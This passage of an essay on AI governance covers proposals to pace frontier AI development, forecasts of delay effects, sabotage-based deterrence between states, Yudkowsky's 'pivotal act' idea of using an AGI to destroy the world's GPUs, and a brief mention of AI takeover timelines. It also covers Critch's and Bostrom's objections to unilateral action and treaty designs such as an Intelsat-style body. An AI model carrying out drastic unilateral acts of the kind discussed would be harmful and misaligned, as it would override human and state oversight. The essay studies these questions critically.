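He called this "pacing" rather than a halt, because companies would continue to train models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he repeated that stopping or pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI.

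In the second essay, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also promised that after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. For the proposed law, he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days.

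Forecasters then estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures below come from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
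| Wait 60 days (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months later, and 3½–5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. The effects are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

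Critics have used such numbers to argue that Anthropic is offering too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. But the estimates also weaken the case against consultation. If postponing a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, a six-week public inquiry before the run might delay them no more than that, provided other research continued. An inquiry that stopped all research would delay them far more.

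Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial" can still be correct. Lifland estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, whereas Amodei was thinking about a company's position among its competitors. A company could lose customers and investors to a rival that released a model six weeks earlier, even if the whole field reached superintelligence at almost the same time. A government that required every company to wait would remove that disadvantage among domestic companies, which is the purpose of Amodei's second step.

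Amodei's proposal expands the group making decisions in stages, from one company to the democracies and then to the rest of the world. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A company leader may sincerely fear the technology and also profit from a rule that holds competitors back. Amodei asks for independent evaluators and public legislation, which would reduce this conflict of interest. He also says that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate.

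Anthropic has conceded that a pause by one developer would change who is in front without producing the wider discussion that is missing. Downes (2026) reproduces the company's statement at second hand in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

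### What rivals do about a lead

The calculations so far have assumed that the rival keeps working at its own pace, but it may react. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described Amodei's September essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. The remarks appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and may partly be a bargaining position. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, so mistrust has not prevented all cooperation.

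A large lead might provoke an attack as well as criticism. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. On this argument, a lead gives a country time for safety work but also gives its rival a reason to act soon. The risk of attack would rise as the lead grew, so a country could not make itself safe just by getting further ahead.

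Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a plan around this reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it secure lasting dominance. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if those failed. Because each side can threaten the other with sabotage, neither should try to win outright. The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and warn that a secret American crash programme would probably invite sabotage.

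Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, see secrecy between rivals as a danger, because a government that cannot see what is happening in a rival's data centre may assume the worst and strike early. They therefore want the powers to make their red lines known and allow some mutual transparency. But they also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists and other hostile groups. Other countries would have little say in their plan, because a few great powers make the threats that keep the peace.

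Deterrence of this kind depends on noticing a bid for dominance in time to stop it. A government can see a new data centre from space, but it may not learn that researchers inside an existing one have found a much better training method. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the time between the first clear sign and a decisive advantage could be short. A country might then sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

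Companies within one country also react to each other. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers push competitors to adopt a successful company's safety practices. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's approach therefore encourages others both to copy its precautions and to race towards superintelligence. The value of this trade-off depends on whether those precautions would be good enough for superintelligence, which Mowshowitz doubts.

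### Pivotal acts and the doubt about institutions

A race plan needs a lead long enough to do safety work and then hold off everyone who follows. A pivotal act is supposed to remove the need to hold them off by making it impossible for them to follow. Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. He defined a pivotal act more narrowly than Arbital does, as a large task, carried out with an AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His standard example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most AI. He said that he did not recommend this and used it only to show roughly how powerful an act would have to be.

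He thought an act of this size was necessary because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Even if the first developer able to destroy the world held back, he expected five more to have the same ability within two years. Each of them would have to be careful too, so one developer's restraint would gain only a little time. He also argued that no weaker act would be enough, because an AI too limited to be dangerous could not stop everyone else.

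Yudkowsky did not expect governments to step in. He has pointed out that Covid-19 killed millions of people without leading to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. If that disaster could not produce one fairly narrow ban, he saw little reason to expect a difficult global agreement on AI, which had not yet caused comparable harm.

The comparison has some force, but governments can respond differently to different dangers. Whether laboratory research had anything to do with Covid-19 remained in dispute, while an AI system that attacked computers would leave records that investigators could examine. Governments also have military reasons to restrain a rival's AI. Yudkowsky himself has since called on governments to halt AI development, in his book with Soares.

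Some forecasts leave little time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Such a short timeline makes any plan that starts with years of negotiation look hopeless. It does not by itself favour a race or a pivotal act, since Christiano concludes that developers should pause until alignment and security are much better.

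### Critch's objection

In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments* that a developer does harm by planning a pivotal act, even if it never carries it out. If a company plans to build AGI and then forcibly shut down every other AGI project, other companies and governments that learn of the plan have good reason to distrust the company. They will be less willing to share safety research or accept its assurances, and more anxious to build AGI first. The plan therefore makes the race more dangerous, and that danger was the original argument for the plan. Critch also expected the plan to cause conflict among staff who disagree about imposing their will on the world.

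He also saw a mistake in the reasoning about institutions. Governments may have ignored warnings about a hypothetical technology, but a developer that had built AGI could show them what it does. A company powerful enough to disable all its rivals would also be unusually able to demonstrate the danger and help design a response. Its failure to persuade people before it had that evidence is a poor guide to whether it could persuade them afterwards.

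Critch developed the alternative in *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, published that June. He agreed that humanity might need a drastic change of direction, but thought that many people and institutions could bring it about through separate actions, which he called a pivotal process. For example, one group might demonstrate a dangerous capability, another might develop a way to monitor chips, and legislatures might require its use. He accepted that involving more actors makes coordination harder, but it also means that nobody has to take such an extreme risk or seize so much power.

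Defenders of pivotal acts can answer that this process may be too slow. In a list published two months after Critch's first essay, Yudkowsky estimates that five more developers will match the leader's capability within two years. A demonstration has to convince every government with a capable developer, including any that suspect a trick, and those governments must then enforce a rule before the least careful developer finishes. The demonstration could also make matters worse by showing ambitious governments that AGI is possible and worth having.

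This reply supports a unilateral act only if the developer could carry it out safely, and Yudkowsky's own argument makes that doubtful. He holds that any AI capable of a pivotal act would also be extremely dangerous. To avoid causing the catastrophe it meant to prevent, the developer would have to solve much of the alignment problem in secret, before its rivals caught up, with few outsiders to check the work.

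A developer may not be able to avoid Critch's first objection by hiding its intention, because competitors have read the same essays and may suspect such a plan wherever a company is secretive and far ahead. A company with no such plan would then need some way to prove it, such as letting outsiders inspect its work, which a company with a plan could not allow. A publicly authorised act, such as the use of force that MIRI's draft treaty allows, would avoid some of the suspicion.

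### The unilateralist's curse

Even a developer with good motives can be wrong about whether its act would help. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can alone take an action that will affect everyone. Each person acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. The estimates contain errors, so whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic member of the group. The larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

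Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that each of *n* actors independently misjudges it as good with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If five actors each independently have a 10% chance (*p* = 0.1) of misjudging a harmful act as beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the act would go ahead only if at least three of them were wrong.

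| Actors able to act alone | Chance that at least one commits the harmful act | Chance that a majority wrongly approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

If Yudkowsky is right that the number of capable developers will grow quickly, the danger of a mistaken pivotal act will grow along with the danger he wants the act to prevent. More developers also make a race more likely. A developer might race because it trusts itself to be more careful than the others, and one overconfident developer can start a race that the rest feel they must join.

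Secrecy makes the curse worse because it hides what other people have concluded. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or harmful, and every actor judges correctly 90% of the time. An actor that thinks the act is good should be 90% confident. If it learns that one equally well-informed actor disagrees, its confidence should fall to 50%. If four others have independently judged the act harmful, the odds are 729 to 1 that the act is harmful. An actor working in secret will never hear those four judgements. It may see that nobody else has acted, but it cannot tell whether the others rejected the idea, were unable to act, or never thought of it.

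Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position talk to each other if possible. Otherwise, they say, each should be less willing to act than their own estimate suggests, perhaps by asking whether most of the others would agree. They call this the principle of conformity. A developer that followed it would not attempt a pivotal act on its own conviction alone.

The principle does not require worldwide consultation. Three judges could meet in private within days, and if each has a 10% chance of error and they err independently, a majority vote reduces that chance to under 3%. This calculation fails if their errors are not independent. For example, if all three rely on the same misleading test results, their vote will be no safer than one person's decision. A company that chose reviewers from its own staff, or from people already committed to its plan, would have this problem.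 Reviewers from rival companies or other governments would probably err more independently, but they would also be more likely to leak the plan.

Requiring everyone's agreement creates the reverse problem, as Bostrom and his co-authors noted. If any of five members can veto a good act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that someone blocks it is again 41%. On the same assumptions, the two-member council in MIRI's treaty would have a 19% chance of blocking a good measure, before counting vetoes that a government casts for its own advantage. With a majority vote among five, the chance of rejecting a good act is 0.9%, the same as the chance of approving a harmful one.

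## The case that legitimacy is a condition of enforcement

A vote can reduce the chance of a wrong decision, but it doesn't make anyone obey the result. If three judges out of five conclude that a foreign data centre is dangerous, they still need its government to shut it down. Some critics of narrow plans think a government will do so reliably only if it accepts the judges' right to decide. Different writers support different parts of this view, which together make an argument with three premises:

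1. Containment needs the lasting cooperation of actors whom nobody can coerce cheaply.
2. Such actors cooperate lastingly only with rules that they regard as legitimate.
3. They regard rules as legitimate only if they have a say in making them and a share of the gains.

Therefore nobody can enforce a containment plan that lacks inclusiveness provisions.

"Legitimate" has its sociological sense here, because the argument depends on what the people and governments who must obey a plan believe about it. The conclusion is a causal claim that exclusion makes a plan fail. Someone could reject that claim and still think exclusion is morally wrong because people have a right to a say in decisions about their own survival. Evidence that states obey unequal treaties would weaken the causal claim but not the moral one.

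### Whose cooperation containment needs

A powerful country can sometimes force a weak one to obey once, but forcing many countries to obey for decades is much harder. ControlAI's plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and throughout that time someone would have to pay for satellites, inspectors, sanctions and perhaps military action. Military action against a nuclear-armed state could lead to greater losses than any government would accept.

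Enforcement also depends on people whom foreign governments can barely reach, such as an engineer who knows about a secret training run. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true size only from defectors.

One uncooperative country may be enough to defeat a plan. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report by mainly Chinese experts, calls this a "barrel effect". A barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and a gap in one country's regulation could likewise endanger every other country.

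A few countries may still be able to coerce the rest by restricting the supply of chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that competitors have struggled to match. If these companies' governments block sales to a country, it cannot quickly build its own supply chain, and an export ban carries far less risk than an air strike.

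This objection means that premise 1 doesn't apply to most governments for now, but it still applies to some important ones. A council of only the United States and China would still need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, which would have no vote on it. China is also developing its own chip industry. Export bans don't affect chips already sold, and smuggling and renting chips abroad weaken the bans further.

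Control over new chips also matters less as training requires fewer of them. Scher and colleagues assume that the number needed falls threefold each year, so a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. Many countries would then have enough old chips for such a run. Premise 1 is therefore weakest in the first year or two of a plan and becomes stronger with time, unless a research ban slows the improvement in training methods.

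### Why states obey rules without a world police

International law has no police force, yet most states follow its rules much of the time, occasionally against their own short-term interest. Thomas Franck's *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) examines why. Franck, a law professor at New York University, found this more interesting than citizens' obedience to national laws, because states face so little coercion.

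Franck argued that a rule itself pulls those it addresses towards compliance when they believe it came from "right process". In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he named four qualities that strengthen this belief. A rule should be clear about what it requires (determinacy), carry recognised signs of authority, such as formal ceremony (symbolic validation), treat like cases alike (coherence), and follow the community's accepted rules for making rules (adherence).

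Franck illustrated determinacy with two treaties on the seabed. The 1958 treaty let a country claim the continental shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or as far beyond that as anyone could exploit its resources, so the boundary moved with technology. The 1982 treaty set detailed distances and measurements. A government can break a vague rule while pretending to interpret it, which is harder with a precise one. A limit on FLOP is precise, but a ban on research that makes AI more capable is vague enough that lawyers could argue about almost any project. Franck accepted that vague rules adapt better to new technology.

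Determinacy doesn't require inclusion, since two governments can write a precise rule as easily as 193 can. Adherence is harder for a narrow plan to achieve. Franck listed four background principles of the international system: states are sovereign and equal; only consent can restrict their sovereignty; consent, once given, binds a state; and membership of the international community commits a state to certain ground rules. A treaty that authorises attacks on a non-party's data centres appears to break the second principle.

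Its defenders could appeal to the fourth and say that no state may endanger all of humanity, whatever it has signed. Franck's theory allows this. He pointed out that the duty to keep agreements cannot itself come from an agreement, so some obligations must have another origin. But a ground rule exists only if the wider community recognises it, and two governments cannot provide that recognition alone.

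Buchanan and Keohane point out that governments may all prefer any of several treaties to none and still disagree about which to support. This problem would arise even if every government wanted a halt. Some might favour MIRI's council of two, and others the council of fifteen in the draft linked to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If each government supports only its favourite, every treaty may end up with too few members. A shared standard of legitimacy gives governments a reason to support a treaty that is good enough.

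Fear and self-interest might achieve the same result. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles even though each rejected the other's political system. Buchanan and Keohane accept that states sometimes comply purely out of self-interest, if the more powerful ones value what the institution does. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own leaders would have enough reason not to build it, whether or not it considered a ban legitimate.

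Governments may fear different things. One that expects to control its own AI will be more afraid of a rival's, and may see cheating on an agreement as the safest course. Interests also change. As training becomes cheaper, breaking a halt becomes easier and more tempting, and a threat to bomb data centres may become less believable because there are more possible targets. A sense of obligation could keep some governments in the agreement after their interests change.

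One of Franck's own examples suggests that respect for accepted rules can affect a state's legal arguments much more than its conduct. When Nicaragua prepared to sue the United States in the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, American lawyers could have invoked a clause that excluded disputes about domestic matters and let the United States decide for itself what counted as domestic. They chose not to use it and raised other objections. The United States lost on jurisdiction, withdrew from the case and refused to comply with the final judgment in 1986.

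Premise 2 is therefore too strong in saying that actors cooperate "only" with rules they think legitimate. A weaker version would say that legitimacy reduces the amount of coercion a plan needs. Iklé's condition for deterrence was *d* × *c* > *g*, where *d* is the chance of detection, *c* the loss that follows and *g* the gain from cheating. Let *m* be the cost that a government attaches to breaking a rule it accepts, even if nobody finds out. The condition becomes:

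***d* × *c* + *m* > *g***

Suppose the gain from cheating, *g*, is 10 and the loss from being caught, *c*, is 16, in invented units. If a potential cheat feels no obligation to comply, inspectors need a better than 62.5% chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the sense of obligation, *m*, is 4, a chance above 37.5% is enough. But if *g* rises to 100 and *c* to 160 while *m* stays at 4, inspectors need a chance above 60%, so legitimacy makes almost no difference.

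A government's own scruples might stop it from cheating for a modest advantage, but probably not from cheating for a lasting monopoly on superintelligence. When a government has that much to gain, legitimacy would have to deter it by making engineers more willing to report violations and other governments more willing to join in sanctions. Only evidence about actual compliance can show how large these effects are.

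### Whether legitimacy requires a say and a share

Premise 3 joins two demands that Franck kept apart, a say in making the rules and a share of the gains. He thought fairness had two components, legitimacy and distributive justice, which could conflict. A say belongs to legitimacy because it concerns process, while a share belongs to distributive justice. A country could get a share without a say if it received cheap AI services from a council it could not influence. Franck believed appeals to either component could persuade states to do what they ought to, so on his account benefit-sharing might improve compliance without making the council more legitimate.

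Buchanan and Keohane offer a standard for judging global institutions that is less demanding than giving every state a vote. They treat most of its requirements as matters of degree, so an institution has a stronger claim to rule when it meets more of them or meets them more fully. The table applies the standard to MIRI's draft treaty.

| Requirement | MIRI's two-member council |
|---|---|
| Democratic states continue to consent | Partly met: democracies choose whether to join, but the founders can then amend the rules without them |
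| The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights | Depends on how members use their power to attack data centres |
| No feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits | Met if the danger is real and a larger council would do no better |
| Its conduct matches its stated rules and goals | Doubtful, because each founder can block inspections of its own sites |
| Outsiders get the information they need to judge and challenge it | Poorly met: other members have no right to what the technical body learns |

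Buchanan and Keohane cite research finding that the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, repeatedly relaxed its conditions in the 1990s for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. A halt whose founders excused themselves or their allies from inspection would invite the same complaint about its conduct, even if its written rules were fair.

The last row of the table may be the easiest to improve. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. Outsiders will reasonably assume the worst. The people running a halt have good reasons to keep training methods secret, but they could publish how many inspections they carried out, what violations they found, and why they changed a limit. None of this would help anyone build a model. Buchanan and Keohane want a strong presumption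 of openness but allow exceptions. They note that bargaining in public can encourage negotiators to take extreme positions, which can make talks collapse.

A council of two could therefore meet much of this standard without giving anyone else a vote. That counts against premise 3, though not decisively. Buchanan and Keohane describe when an institution has the right to rule, but other governments may refuse to recognise that right until they get a seat.

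Buchanan and Keohane also explain why a state's signature may not show that it consented freely. A small democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, because staying out would cost it too much, so its consent is only partly voluntary. A country that joins a halt to avoid sanctions or sabotage has even less choice. But they also think that weak states generally have more to fear from strong ones acting outside institutions than within them. This supports MIRI's claim that an unequal treaty may still be better for small countries than no treaty.

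*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives a different reason for giving more people a say. It argues that the study of existential risks (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) relies too heavily on unusual values, including the belief that a good future should contain enormous numbers of technologically enhanced beings. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp argue that it is highly risky to give such a small minority privileged influence over humanity's fate.

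This criticism applies to containment plans because knowledge of AI cannot settle how much people should give up to avoid a danger. MIRI's researchers think that a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify a halt that might last for decades. Someone who hopes that AI will cure a relative's disease might agree that the chance is 10% and still oppose the halt. Cremer and Kemp also complain that researchers dismiss bans on dangerous technology too quickly, and they point to a 1976 convention that seems to have curtailed military research on changing the weather. If they are right that the field is unusually attached to technological progress, giving more people a say could increase support for a halt.

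Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use a catastrophe, or the threat of one, to seize power. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, introduces a BBC article in which Kemp warned that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to Cremer and Kemp, it allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution, and its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. They add that temporary powers often become permanent, and that the routine use of such powers contributed to the fall of the Roman and Weimar Republics. Human extinction would be a larger threat than any of these governments faced, and governments could use it to justify more extreme measures.

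Some statistical evidence supports this fear. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) concluded from governments' behaviour after natural disasters that governments probably use the disasters as a pretext to increase their power. The harm to basic rights was larger where the law made it easier to declare an emergency. Governments may behave differently under an international treaty, but the finding is still a reason to look closely at how a plan defines an emergency. Under MIRI's draft, emergency changes to training limits expire after thirty days, but an emergency attack on a data centre is reviewed only after the damage is done.

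These examples support the moral claim much better than the causal one. Governments that abused emergency powers often enforced them successfully, sometimes for many years. The danger Kemp describes comes from a plan that works and gives its enforcers too much power. Giving more governments a vote might not reduce that danger, since some of them would welcome the same powers at home. Expiry dates and independent courts would address it more directly.

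A supporter of narrow plans can also argue that good results confer legitimacy. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement. Buchanan and Keohane allow something similar when an institution fails to meet one or two of their requirements, no workable alternative exists, and life without the institution would be bad enough. A halt that prevented human extinction would seem to qualify.

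But a successful halt has no visible result. If no catastrophe occurs, those who doubted the danger will conclude that they were right and that they lost years of progress for nothing. Supporters of a vaccination campaign can point to falling deaths, whereas supporters of a halt would have to rely on test results and near misses, which sceptics would believe only if they trusted whoever reported them. Inspectors and scientists from countries outside the founding group could help build that trust. Buchanan and Keohane make their exception only for an institution with the means and the political will to correct its faults, but MIRI's council may never grow beyond its two founders.

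### AI proposals with broad representation

The World Internet Conference applies the argument to AI most directly. It wants a global system centred on the United Nations, and warns that rule-making by a single actor would lose public trust and deal less effectively with complex risks. It cites a survey of 40 countries in which only 6 had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. Seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and 118, mostly poorer countries, in none.

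These figures show that many countries are absent, but not that their absence makes rules harder to enforce. Some initiatives come from small clubs such as the Group of Seven, which other countries cannot simply join, and others are voluntary statements with nothing to enforce. A country might also sign all five declarations and ignore them. The World Internet Conference complains that some major countries dominate negotiations and then withdraw, which is a failure by states that had plenty of influence.

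Its case for sharing the gains is more concrete. It reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers and that, relative to income, AI chips can cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones. Such countries may have to follow expensive rules they did not help write, for a technology that has brought them little. The World Internet Conference therefore proposes development funds, shared technology and duties that vary with a country's abilities. It also proposes hearings on how global bodies reach major decisions.

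The proposal also reflects political interests. The report criticises export controls on technology, which restrict China, and promotes China's own diplomatic initiatives. A UN-centred system would also weaken American influence over the rules. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but an American government would be unlikely to treat it as neutral advice. The report also acknowledges that international negotiations usually take years, while AI systems change in months or even weeks.

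Christoph (2024) makes a more detailed proposal in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a report for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. A treaty under the UN would ban unauthorised development of AGI and set up a joint research programme. All members would sit in a general assembly, while a smaller executive council would lead operations and enforce policy. Major powers would keep strategic influence, and smaller countries would have guaranteed access to the benefits.

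Christoph's threshold for a training run is 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the level at which MIRI's draft bans training, but about nine times the level at which it starts to require inspectors' approval, so MIRI's narrower plan would cover smaller runs. The timing of Christoph's plan is a greater weakness. He expects the organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational, with the first two spent on legal foundations. If computing needs fall threefold each year, a single chip could do the work of the sixteen in MIRI's draft after about two and a half years. Christoph's plan could meet that deadline only if a ban on research took effect in the first phase, well before the rest of the organisation was ready.

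Another proposal would give many states the power to stop AI development directly. It builds on a deterrence plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors, in which a few great powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects. An international body would gather most advanced computing power in a few closely watched facilities, and a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch them off remotely. No group of powerful states could then protect a dangerous project by refusing to act, and smaller countries would have real influence.

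Suppose ten countries share the switch and any three can use it. If each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a project, the chance that they fail to stop a dangerous one is less than one in a million. On the same assumption, MIRI's council would fail to act 19% of the time, because both of its members must agree. But the ten countries would also wrongly stop a safe project about 7% of the time, compared with 1% for the council. That is a good tradeoff for a halt plan, because a needless pause is much easier to repair than a catastrophe.

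Real governments wouldn't judge independently, though. Three allies might switch off a facility to help a fourth catch up, or all ten might rely on the same faulty intelligence. The proposal also lets individual states attack the facilities as a last resort, so the most alarmed government could still act alone. Under the proposal, willing states would also press reluctant ones to join, partly by announcing in advance which AI projects would lead them to intervene. Some countries would therefore join for fear of the consequences of staying out, and would get their share of the power only afterwards.

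## The case for starting with a few states and admitting others later

Some plans ask most countries to join first and receive a share of power later. Supporters think this order can ease the conflict between speed and inclusion. The few states that matter most reach an agreement, promise terms on which others can join, and admit them once the rules are working.

In the invented example, the narrow plan's chance of success was 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the inclusive plan's was 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A staged plan is meant to start as quickly as the narrow one and last as well as the inclusive one, which would give it a chance of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This works only if the founders do admit more states later and outsiders expect them to. Otherwise its chance is still 0.30, the same as the narrow plan's.

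### Intelsat's two stages

The main precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, recommends it as a model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. It wanted partners partly because the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, and a shared system that served poor countries would be a propaganda victory. It also needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. Congress committed the country to an international system in August 1962. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

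Forethought gives three reasons for this speed. First, the American government was in a hurry to forestall a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Second, it negotiated with few countries. Within a month of the 1962 law, it had decided to leave out the United Nations and the developing world, because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall any UN talks and that poorer countries would demand one vote each. Third, the negotiators called the deal interim so they could put off their hardest disagreements.

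Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. Newcomers together could receive no more than 17%, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On certain urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay a decision on those matters but not block it permanently.

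In return for this control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The target date for the new terms was 1 January 1970. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, could join the permanent system, and every party could help set general policy.

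The INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference opened in February 1969. *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) records that Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria sat in the seven-country group that reorganised the work programme on membership, structure and voting. The United States had kept developing countries out of the original talks, but they were now helping to frame the permanent rules. The new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. It also took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the network.

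INTELSAT's permanent terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late, with more than 60 member states. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) also lists states that joined later, including China in 1977, the year after the government in Taiwan withdrew.

The United States kept its promise, but it had sought to prolong the interim stage and had the legal means to do so. The interim agreement stayed in force until it was replaced, which required the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the votes. The United States always had more than half the votes, so it could have blocked the second stage indefinitely.

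Forethought gives two reasons why the United States traded later control for control at the start. It expected to lose much of that later control anyway, because everyone thought the American technological lead would shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position. The choices that mattered most to Washington, such as the type of satellite, also came early.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would race to build AGI and then superintelligence, trying to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of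 the chip industry.

Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so its plan only lets China join later. The plan also excludes Taiwan as a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely. Forethought calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks such a group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI.

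Members would invest in the project and vote in proportion to their shares, which the draft divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% |

A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked members and had verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. That limit is a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft halt. Even if it never joined, such a country would receive a share of the reserved 10% of profits, half of which would be divided equally between countries and half by population. It could also buy restricted access to the project's AI and trade in AI products, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would get further profits, the right to buy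 advanced chips, and influence over decisions. A country that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, including what goals developers give the AI, when to deploy it, and whether to amend the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, which leaves later members at most 33%, just too little to block a decision. Later members can therefore affect the outcome only when the founders disagree, even on changes to the voting rules.

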